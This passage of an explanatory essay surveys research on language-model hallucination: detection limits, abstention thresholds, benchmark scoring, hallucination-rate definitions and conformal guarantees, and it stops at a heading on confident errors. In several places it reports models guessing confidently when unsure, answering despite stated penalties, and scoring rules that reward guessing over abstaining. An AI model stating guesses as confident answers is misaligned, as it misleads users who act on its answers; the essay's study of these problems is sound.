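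All these limits apply when the program learns only from true statements. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if it is also given false statements labelled as false, it can achieve both validity and breadth for any list of candidates. It can then rule out an overly broad candidate, because a labelled falsehood will eventually contradict it. They see this as an argument for training models further with human feedback.

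### Whether a program can detect every hallucination

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar game to study whether a second program could catch a model's mistakes if the model cannot be made perfect. This detector sees true statements one at a time and can check whether the model could produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model ever produces a false statement.

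They prove that detection is possible exactly when identifying the truth is possible. One direction is straightforward, because a program that has identified the truth can compare the model's statements with it. For the other direction, suppose we have a working detector. We can test each candidate for the truth by giving it to the detector as if it were a model. The detector rejects any candidate that contains falsehoods, and the examples rule out any that lacks a true statement, leaving only the truth.

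The arithmetic progressions show how a detector fails. Suppose the model can produce any integer, and an adversary shows the detector the true examples 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The truth might be "0 and above", which would make every negative number a hallucination, so the detector must at some point report one. As soon as it does, the adversary reveals −1. Now the truth might be "−1 and above", so after more examples the detector must again report a hallucination, and the adversary then reveals −2. If this continues forever, the truth includes every integer, so the model never hallucinated, but the detector reported that it did infinitely many times.

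(Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on. They state that no detector exists for it, but this appears to be a mistake. The greatest common divisor of the examples eventually identifies the right set, so by their own theorem detection is possible.)

Detection becomes possible for every list of candidates when falsehoods are labelled. The detector reports no hallucination until it finds a statement labelled false that the model can produce. If the model can produce a falsehood, that falsehood will eventually appear with its label.

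This is only limited reassurance, because the game assumes that every possible statement eventually gets a correct label. A verdict of "no hallucinations" is also never final, since the next label might overturn it. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a reliable detector needs. Still, the result fits some practical experience they cite, in which a detector that Azaria and Mitchell trained on sentences marked true or false did significantly better than methods based on the model's output probabilities.

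The impossibility result also concerns judging all of a model's possible outputs at once. A program can still check a single claim, such as that 8,051 is composite.

### Tasks that take too long

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) bases its argument on computing time. For a prompt of N tokens, the main operation in a typical language model takes about N² × d steps, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The number of steps doesn't depend on how hard the question is. Sikka and Sikka report that one small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the prompt was about renewable energy or an equation.

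Their theorem states that a language model, or an agent built on one, will unavoidably hallucinate in response to a prompt containing a task that needs on the order of n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N. The proof cites Hartmanis and Stearns's 1965 time-hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have enough extra time.

In *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, Landymore identifies the two as Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, and his son Varin. The headline greatly overstates what they proved, and the proof has several gaps.

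The step count is for producing a single token, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers performs the operation 10,000 times. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, partly because the basic operation stays the same, but an ordinary processor also carries out long computations by performing a great many very simple operations. Their better reason is that many tasks would need far more reasoning tokens than models are allowed. This is a real limit, but it depends on how long developers let a model run.

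Their example of matrix multiplication doesn't work either. The standard method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. But the matrices contain 2n² numbers, so a prompt that writes them out has at least 2n² tokens, and N² is at least 4n⁴. A single pass through the model therefore already involves more than n³ steps. (Having enough steps doesn't mean that the model uses them to multiply correctly, of course.)

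A third example is more persuasive. Listing every string of length k made from two letters takes 2^k steps, which eventually exceeds any polynomial. Xu and colleagues tested this task on models from 2024 and earlier, instructing them not to reply with a script. The best model, a version of GPT-4, listed all the strings of a's and b's up to length 6 but failed at length 7, although the 128 strings of that length would have fitted easily into its context window of 128,000 tokens. The same model listed every string of length 5 made from a, b and c, but failed when the letters were x, y and z. These failures look like ordinary mistakes, and they occurred long before any limit on computing time would apply.

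Models can now call tools, and a program of a few lines can list those strings perfectly. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one, and mention composite systems as a way to reduce the problem. Tools do not remove every limit. For example, a computer that checks whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with every alternative would have to examine about 10¹⁷ routes, and each additional city greatly increases that number. But this limit applies to computers in general, not just to language models.

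Even when a task really is too long, the model doesn't have to state a falsehood, because it could reply that it cannot complete the task. Sikka and Sikka do not consider this response. They also count an accidentally correct answer as a hallucination, which is very different from the word's usual meaning.

### A program that answers only from a table

OpenAI argues instead that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a language model can abstain when it is uncertain. An extreme case is a program with a table of 1,000 birthdays copied from a reliable register. It answers questions about those birthdays from the table and responds to everything else with "I don't know". It never states a falsehood as long as the table is correct and the program matches each question to the right person.

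None of the theorems contradicts this. By the definition of Xu and colleagues, the program hallucinates whenever someone asks for a birthday it doesn't have, but those "hallucinations" are all abstentions. It would lose Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game because it never produces anything new. It has almost no breadth, and *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) makes the same point about any generator that just memorises its training examples. (At the other extreme, a generator that can produce every string has complete breadth and no protection against hallucination.)

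Hallucinations are also easy to detect in this program. A detector can mark each entry in the table when it appears among the true examples, and report a hallucination until every entry is marked. Every entry will eventually be marked if and only if the table is correct. So the impossibility result only applies to models that can produce infinitely many different statements.

A truthful program can be more useful than this one, which couldn't say whether a lease permits subletting or even whether 8,051 is composite. If we add a routine that tests whether a whole number is composite, the program can answer infinitely many more questions, given enough time and memory, and still never state a falsehood. We can keep extending its coverage this way as long as each new part is reliable.

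No system can correctly answer every question, because no general method can decide whether any given program ever stops. This limit is more troubling than the diagonal argument of Xu and colleagues, which relies on correct answers defined to differ from the model's, because whether a program stops is already fixed. Any system that never makes a false statement must therefore leave some of these questions unanswered. The incompleteness of proof systems sets a related limit in mathematics.

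The theorems therefore do not rule out a system that makes no false statements, provided it leaves some questions unanswered. For most lists of candidates, they show that the whole truth cannot be learned from true examples alone. A detector given only true statements cannot, in general, detect hallucinations perfectly, but one also given labelled falsehoods can in the long run.

OpenAI accepts the limit on coverage. It expects that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions cannot be answered. So it disagrees with Xu and colleagues mostly about whether an abstention counts as a hallucination, and OpenAI's usage is more sensible.

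The harder problem is the practical one of deciding when to abstain, because a language model has no list of the questions it can answer correctly, as a lookup program does. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply answer "I don't know", whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer correctly.

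## Declining to answer, and how scoring discourages it

Whether a model should answer when it is unsure depends on how bad a mistake is compared with saying nothing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to earn

p − (1 − p) × L

points by giving it. Abstaining earns zero, so answering is better only if

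p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. The table lists t for four penalties, along with the expected score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

| Penalty for an error, L | Threshold, t | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a model that is 80% likely to be right should answer when the penalty for an error is 3 points but abstain when it is 9. If the model has no record of someone's birthday, any date it gives has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it should abstain whenever the penalty is more than 1/364 of a point.

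An equivalent scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. If t is 0.75, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues use this version in their experiment because they think its incentives are easier to understand.

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) dealt with pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow's optimal system rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold set by the costs of errors and rejections. With the scores used here, that threshold is L/(1 + L).

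Choosing a value for L is harder. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't give numbers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up capacity limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up acronym, and that overstating the limit is worse than making small mistakes when helping a student study. A single penalty for all errors is therefore a simplification.

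### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. It gives "I don't know" the same score as a false statement, which amounts to setting L to zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible responses. At least one possible response must be right, so at least one has some chance of being right, and giving it earns more on average than the zero for abstaining. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

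They show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that includes one about the years when Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. The grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They first gave two older OpenAI models the questions alone, then repeated the test, telling the models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess.

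| Model and instruction | No answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 63.2% | 16.0% | 20.8% |
| o4-mini, question only | 2.6% | 20.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 1.5% | 21.8% | 76.7% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 0.4% | 20.2% | 79.3% |

(The figures for the question alone differ somewhat from those in OpenAI's earlier comparison.)

When given only the question, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes more than three times as many errors. A penalty of only a tenth of a point per error would reverse the ranking. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the first test came from abstaining more often rather than from a lack of knowledge.

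GPT-5-mini also seems to have chosen well when to abstain. About 43% of its answers were right when it wasn't told to guess. Telling it to guess added about 62 answers per 100 questions, and roughly 9% of those extra answers were right.

Many tests score models by accuracy. Of the ten influential evaluations Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and the credit was small. WildBench marks responses to real user requests out of 10, with a suggested score of 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem and 5 or 6 for a fair response that contains hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

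Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. A technique that replaces false answers with abstentions may appear to make a model worse if it also removes a few lucky guesses. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more hallucination tests will help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

### Putting the penalty in the question

They propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an *open rubric*. The model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do in exams. With a closed rubric, the model sees the question but not the scoring rule.

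To test the idea, they asked whether each kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers are consistent. It gives the first answer if they are and abstains if they are not. When the stated penalty is zero, abstaining is pointless, so the model instead picks the better of its two answers.

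They ran this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026 with four of the leading models at the time. Each cell below shows the average score without the remedy, then with it.

| Model | Rule hidden, L = 0 | Rule hidden, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
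| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The remedy lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, but raises every model's score when the rule is stated. Going by the first two columns, the remedy cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9% and lowered its accuracy by 10 points. Most users would probably welcome that trade, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

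The remedy also helps every model when errors carry a penalty of 1 that the model isn't told about, so penalising errors is enough to make the remedy worthwhile. Stating the scoring rule lets the same model do well on both plain accuracy and penalised scores. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9 points of accuracy just from being told that wrong answers carried no penalty. However, the comparison at a stated penalty of zero slightly favours the proposal, because the remedy there is a different procedure that never abstains.

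Stating the rule also helps reveal overconfidence. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so each would have done better replying "I don't know" to every question. A negative average at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not abstain nearly enough.

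Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a closed rubric is closer to ordinary use. With suitable penalties, it could also test whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. Their three categories of right, wrong and no answer leave out hedged replies such as "I would guess 1837", which users often want. They also used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table should not be read as a ranking of the four models.

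The first limit seems the most important, because a model that abstains well when told that each error loses 3 points might still guess when someone asks for a birthday. The experiment shows that open rubrics would reward better behaviour in tests. It doesn't show that the behaviour would carry over to conversations without a rubric.

### What a hallucination rate is a share of

Published hallucination rates use different denominators, and this can matter more than the difference between two models. The results for the question alone give each of the older OpenAI models three error rates:

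| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 21% | 77% |
| questions the model answered | 57% | 79% |
| questions the model did not get right | 25% | 97% |

The third rate is the one used by AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three figures for the current version:

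- *Accuracy* is right answers divided by all questions.
- *Hallucination rate* is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, which means wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions together.
- *Net score* rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. It runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. This corresponds to L = 1.

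The hallucination rate thus estimates how often a model states a falsehood when it fails to give the right answer. It is a poor measure of how often a user will meet a falsehood, because that also depends on how much the model knows. For example, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) reports rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for the smaller GLM-5.2, and concludes that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much. But GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% in an earlier snapshot from Artificial Analysis, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. If GLM-5.2 hypothetically got 30% right, it would have given wrong answers to about 20%, which is more than half of GPT-5.5's share.

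The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns a correct answer. Suppose a model gets 79 questions out of 100 right, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 9. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it then learns the answer to one of the questions it abstained on, the rate rises to 12/20, or 60%, although it makes no more errors than before.

This could affect a prominent ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in its general Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating. This is a real change from evaluations that gave abstention no credit. But if the second component is simply 100% minus the hallucination rate, the newly learned answer adds 0.10 points through accuracy and subtracts 0.14 through hallucination, so the index falls. The net score doesn't have this problem.

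### How current models score

Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) on the current version of AA-Omniscience. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model gave wrong answers to about 12% of questions and partial answers or none to about 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be about 57%, as in the example above. *Behold Mythos!* reports a similar pattern for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, which came first for accuracy on the older questions but 15th for avoiding hallucination.

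Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). It therefore gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of all questions. It must also have abstained on, or only partly answered, about a third of them or more, since otherwise its net score would have matched Fable 5.2's.

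Which of the two is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. At a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 is ahead. At a penalty of 9, it would score about 79 − 9 × 12, or −29, which is worse than never answering. Carbon would score at least 24. Fable 5.2 might do better if it were told about the penalty. Fable 5.2 would be the better choice for a pub quiz, but Carbon looks preferable for someone who will act on the answers without checking them.

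A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge, however. The third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

Net scores have risen rapidly over the past year. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the first 40 models tested had a positive net score, and that Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that Anthropic's models did well by hallucinating less, and OpenAI's and xAI's mostly by knowing more. The best net score is now 67, even though Artificial Analysis has since lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy.

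Developers also publish figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses past ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and measures how often a new response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra does substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, but warns that it expects error rates to be much higher than in normal use because it chose difficult conversations.

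The Next Web (2026) reports an improvement from 12.2% to 4.2% but doesn't specify what the percentages are shares of. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is coincidentally also 4.2%, but it is a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, so the two numbers cannot be compared. Neither of OpenAI's measures counts abstentions, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from answering less often.

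According to Anthropic's mostly qualitative account, Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions when it had no access to outside sources, and it gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, although a test of accuracy alone would have shown an improvement.

Results can also depend on the language of the question. One multilingual test takes facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language and asks about them in 12 languages. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview had the lowest share of incorrect answers of the models compared, at 12.1%.

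### What abstention guarantees

The threshold rule works only if p is the real chance of being right. If a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and it answers only when it is more than 90% sure, then on average fewer than 10% of its answers will be wrong. But if it is 95% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time, the same rule will have it answer every question and get 40% of them wrong. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, it would lose an average of 3 points per question.

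There is good evidence that confidence is often unreliable in this way. The four models that scored below zero were told when to abstain and still answered too often. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, it found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Reliability in one area may not carry over to another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding from a biology exercise that Mythos 5.2 was highly capable at reviewing literature but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty".

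Checking whether a model's answers agree can catch random guesses but miss errors learned in training. If a model picks a birthday at random, a second attempt has only a 1 in 365 chance of giving the same date, so the check will nearly always catch the guess. But a model that has learned that bixonimania is a real disease may well give that answer both times. The check would then pass a false answer, and the agreement might make the user trust it more.

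Abstention by itself guarantees nothing about the answers a model does give. A guarantee requires evidence that the model's confidence in those answers is reliable for the kind of question being asked. Conformal abstention tries to provide that evidence by using past questions with known answers to set the confidence level below which the model declines to answer.

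## Statistical guarantees on a model's answers

Conformal prediction uses a set of labelled past cases to bound the error rate on new cases of the same kind. It treats the model as a black box and needs only a score for each answer, which doesn't have to be a calibrated confidence. The guarantee is valid even if the score is bad, but it is then usually useless.

### Why a threshold can carry a guarantee

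If you shuffle 100 cards with different numbers on them and hide the last one, the hidden number is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In conformal prediction, the hidden card represents the new case and the other 99 represent labelled cases.

This reasoning assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they could be shuffled without changing their joint distribution. The assumption holds for independent draws from the same source, but it may not hold when the past cases are last year's questions and the new ones are this year's.

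The usual version, *split* conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Set aside n questions that played no part in building the model or its scores, and label the errors in the model's answers.
2. For each labelled case, work out how strict a filter would have to be to remove every error from the answer. This is the case's score.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the target error rate.
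4. Use that score as the filter's threshold for new answers.

With 99 labelled cases and a 10% target, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If there are no ties, the new case's score has exactly a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. In general, the theorem puts this probability, known as the coverage, between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), here between 90% and 91%. The range allows for rounding. With 100 cases, for example, 101 × 0.9 = 90.9 is rounded up to position 91, and the coverage is 91/101, or about 90.1%.

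The method also needs at least nine cases for a 10% target. With only eight, step 3 would require the ninth smallest score, which does not exist.

### Removing doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies this method to text. A model writes an answer, and a second prompt splits it into separate claims. Each claim gets a confidence score, a program deletes the claims that score below the threshold, and the model joins the rest into a paragraph. The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, *every* remaining claim is true.

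Their most successful scoring method had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counted how many of them contained each claim. Suppose the five claims in a biography score 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1, and a labeller finds that the claim scoring 2 is false. The filter then has to remove every claim that scores 2 or less, including the one that scores 1, which may well be true.

They tested the method on the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves, because they had found extensive errors in the crowd-workers' labels from earlier studies. They then split each dataset in half 1,000 times, set the threshold on one half and measured the results on the other. The approximate trade-offs for the counting score were:

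| Task | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25% | 80% | half |
| Questions typed into Google | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| Competition mathematics | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

These are large gains from a method that leaves the model unchanged. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*. This is sensible because models often have to guess facts like birthdays.

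However, the filter can only delete. In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It wrongly took the middle term to be i and gave the total as 3i. The filtered answer kept the correct steps for the other two terms, so everything in it was true, but the reader still had to work out the sum.

The guarantee also averages over the random choice of labelled cases. When only 25 cases were used to set the threshold, the measured factuality had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits. Part of that spread presumably came from testing on only 25 cases. Still, a developer who labels one small set and aims for 80% factuality could end up with a filter that achieves 70%.

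### Withholding the whole answer

A reply to a question about someone's birthday makes only one claim, so the filter has to keep it or withhold it. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) count how many of ten further responses match the model's main response, and the system abstains if the count is below a threshold. They choose the lowest threshold for which

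(errors on the labelled cases + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 labelled cases and a 10% target, this allows nine errors. The added 1 covers the possibility that the system gets the new question wrong too.

This guarantee bounds wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. A system that answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets ten wrong meets a 10% target, even though half of its answers are false. In the experiments, a much smaller share of the answers were wrong. One test asked when somebody could have visited a place, given an account of their day. With 3,200 labelled cases and a 10% target, Gemini Pro abstained on 11.7% of the questions and answered 8.2% wrongly, which is about 9.3% of the answers it gave. When the score was the probability the model gave to its own wording, the error rate was about the same but the system abstained on 21.9% of the questions.

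Users probably care more about the error rate among the answers they receive. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, bounds that rate and shows how much a system must withhold to achieve it. If the model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the target is α, the system must abstain on at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of them. For example, suppose a model gets 40 questions out of 100 wrong and the target is 10%. Even with a perfect score, so that the system withheld only wrong answers, it would have to withhold a third of all answers.

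Real scores are worse than that. Kotte tested six open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. At strict targets, the best of three methods could certify a threshold for only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. On one set of Google queries, the five smaller models were wrong 80% of the time on average, so they would have had to abstain on at least 78% of questions to meet a 10% error target. This minimum falls quickly as models improve. A model that is wrong 15% of the time needs to withhold only about 6% of its answers to meet the same target, provided that its score singles out wrong answers.

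### Meeting the target with an empty page

Conformal factuality counts an answer with no claims as a success, because such an answer contains no false ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore measured how often any claims remained after filtering and whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question. Many outputs were empty at high factuality targets.

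Better scores allow more claims to be kept at the same target. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) learned a weighted combination of four scores, which raised the average share of medical claims kept at a 90% target from 24% to 39%. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims as well as or better than general language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

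Another remedy is to lower the guaranteed probability so that more of the answer can be kept. Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee would have required removing nearly the whole answer, so their method lowered the guarantee to 63% and kept almost all of it. Across their medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the filtered answers were free of unsupported claims. I would not call a 63% guarantee reassuring in medicine, but an answer with a known 37% risk of error is more informative than no answer.

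### An average over everybody's questions

A conformal guarantee applies to the average error rate across all questions, so a legal assistant could meet a 10% error target while getting every question about subletting wrong, if those made up only 5% of the total.

Cherian and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. With a single threshold for everyone, the error rate was higher for people whose pages received fewer views. Their alternative lets the threshold depend on features of the question, and its guarantee holds separately for each group the developer specifies in advance. The filter then deletes more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones. Even so, the scores were weak enough that the main experiment allowed up to three false claims per biography.

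Without strong assumptions about the data, a method that guarantees coverage for each individual question has to give uninformative answers, because it has no other cases exactly like that question. Small groups have a similar problem. With the ordinary method, eight labelled cases are too few to support a 10% target.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more flexible method that learns a correction to the scores from a numerical representation of each prompt. In its experiments, coverage varied less between kinds of prompt, but the formal guarantee still holds only on average.

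### When new questions differ from the labelled ones

Exchangeability can fail because users start asking about different things or because the developer replaces the model. Chen and colleagues tested the second case by setting thresholds with labelled claims from GPT-4 and applying them to answers from a small Qwen model. Factuality fell below the target in some tests, most clearly in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the labelled set restored the guarantee but left many more outputs empty.

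Kotte's results are starker. When he moved thresholds from one dataset to another on which the model's error rate exceeded the target, the system missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold as answers came in didn't fix those cases, though it helped when the questions changed gradually. A monitor that was given the correct answer after every question did better by refusing to certify any of the 16, but a company that already had all the correct answers would have little need for the model.

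A system can instead try to recognise unfamiliar questions before answering them. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) does this when translating instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must happen over time. It compares each instruction with its nearest neighbours in a reference set and defers those that look unusual. The theorem for this filter limits how often it defers ordinary instructions (false alarms), but not how many unfamiliar ones get through. According to the paper, no procedure working from finite data can detect them all.

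Drift is hard to detect because the threshold stays the same and the system keeps answering. Nobody learns that the guarantee has lapsed until someone labels new cases.

### Who decided what was true

The guarantee covers only agreement with the labels. If the labellers had believed that bixonimania was a real disease, a conformal filter could have passed claims about it and still met its target.

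Human labelling is slow, so researchers often use language models instead. In their medical experiments, Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check whether a reference answer supported each claim, and another language model had written many of the reference answers. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled claims by hand but still had to make judgement calls, such as counting subjective claims as correct.

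Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues measured how often automatic checks misjudged whether a response to the scheduling puzzles matched the right answer. A standard measure of word overlap made 45 mistakes in 100 cases. Asking the model to compare the two texts reduced this to four. They calculate that the true error rate could still be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one on average, so a measured rate of 8% might mean a true rate of 13%.

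### Asking the same question several times

Several of these scores rely on agreement between repeated answers. Repetition can also reduce errors directly. If three independent runs are each wrong 20% of the time, they are all wrong only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, state the general rule. If each run is right with probability p, then N independent runs are all wrong with probability

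(1 − p)ᴺ

This shows that at least one of the three runs is probably right, but not which one. A majority vote among them is wrong up to 10.4% of the time, a much smaller improvement than 0.8% suggests.

Rautenberg and Schippkus use a *judge*, a separate call to a language model that accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. An accepted answer then has a 7.7% chance of being wrong. If a majority of three further independent judges must also accept the answer, that chance falls to 1.5%, and it falls exponentially as the number of judges grows.

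The experiments matched these formulas closely, but they simulated the judges with a program that flipped the true verdict at random 25% of the time. This made the judges' mistakes independent by construction. A real judge that finds a particular false answer convincing may accept it on every vote. The experiments therefore confirm the arithmetic but don't show that real judges satisfy its assumptions.

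The same difficulty affects the answers themselves. Starting each run in a fresh conversation makes the random choices independent, but every run uses the same model with the same gaps and false beliefs. An overall error rate of 20% can therefore mean very different things:

| Source of the errors | One run wrong | All three runs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A 20% chance of a slip on every question | 20% | 0.8% |
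| Half slips, half fixed misconceptions | 20% | 10.1% |
| A fixed misconception on 20% of questions | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, p is zero for a fifth of the questions, so no number of runs will produce a right answer to them. Someone who knows only the overall error rate cannot tell which row applies.

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *HalluGuard*. They bound a model's error by the distance from the truth to the model's average answer, plus the distance from that average to the answer it gives. In their bound, running the model more times shrinks only the second distance. They acknowledge that the full bound is impractical to compute for a large model, so it is more useful for explaining the limits of repetition than for measuring them.

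### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, turns disagreement into a number. A program samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and estimates the probability pᵢ of each group. The entropy is

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If ten answers all name Paris, even in different words, the entropy is 0 bits. If they split evenly between two cities, it is 1 bit, and if all ten differ, it is about 3.3 bits. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

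Semantic entropy by itself does not guarantee an error rate. It can serve as the score in a conformal method, and Kotte uses it as one of his six scores. Choosing a cutoff that works well on past questions does not provide a guarantee either. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets its thresholds on held-out data and explicitly claims no conformal guarantee for them.

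### What disagreement between programs proves

Agreement is easier to interpret for code. If two programs for the same task give different outputs on the same input, at least one of them must be wrong, and anyone can run both to confirm the disagreement. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a theorem. Their *incoherence* is the probability that two independently generated programs disagree on a random input, and

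incoherence ≤ 2 × error rate

because a disagreement requires an error in the first program or the second. If pairs of programs disagree 30% of the time, the error rate must be at least 15%.

They tested 16 language models on two standard sets of programming tasks, usually generating ten programs per task. Disagreement among the programs revealed 69% of the tasks with errors on one set and 66% on the other, with no false positives. Generating 50 programs instead of ten raised the detection rate by 8 percentage points.

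Disagreement between programs is strong evidence of error, but programs that agree can still be wrong. Ten sorting programs might all crash on an empty list, and their incoherence would be zero. The theorem also assumes that each task has exactly one correct behaviour. If a user asks for a sorted list without specifying the order, one program might sort in ascending order and another in descending order, and both could be reasonable.

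### Confident errors

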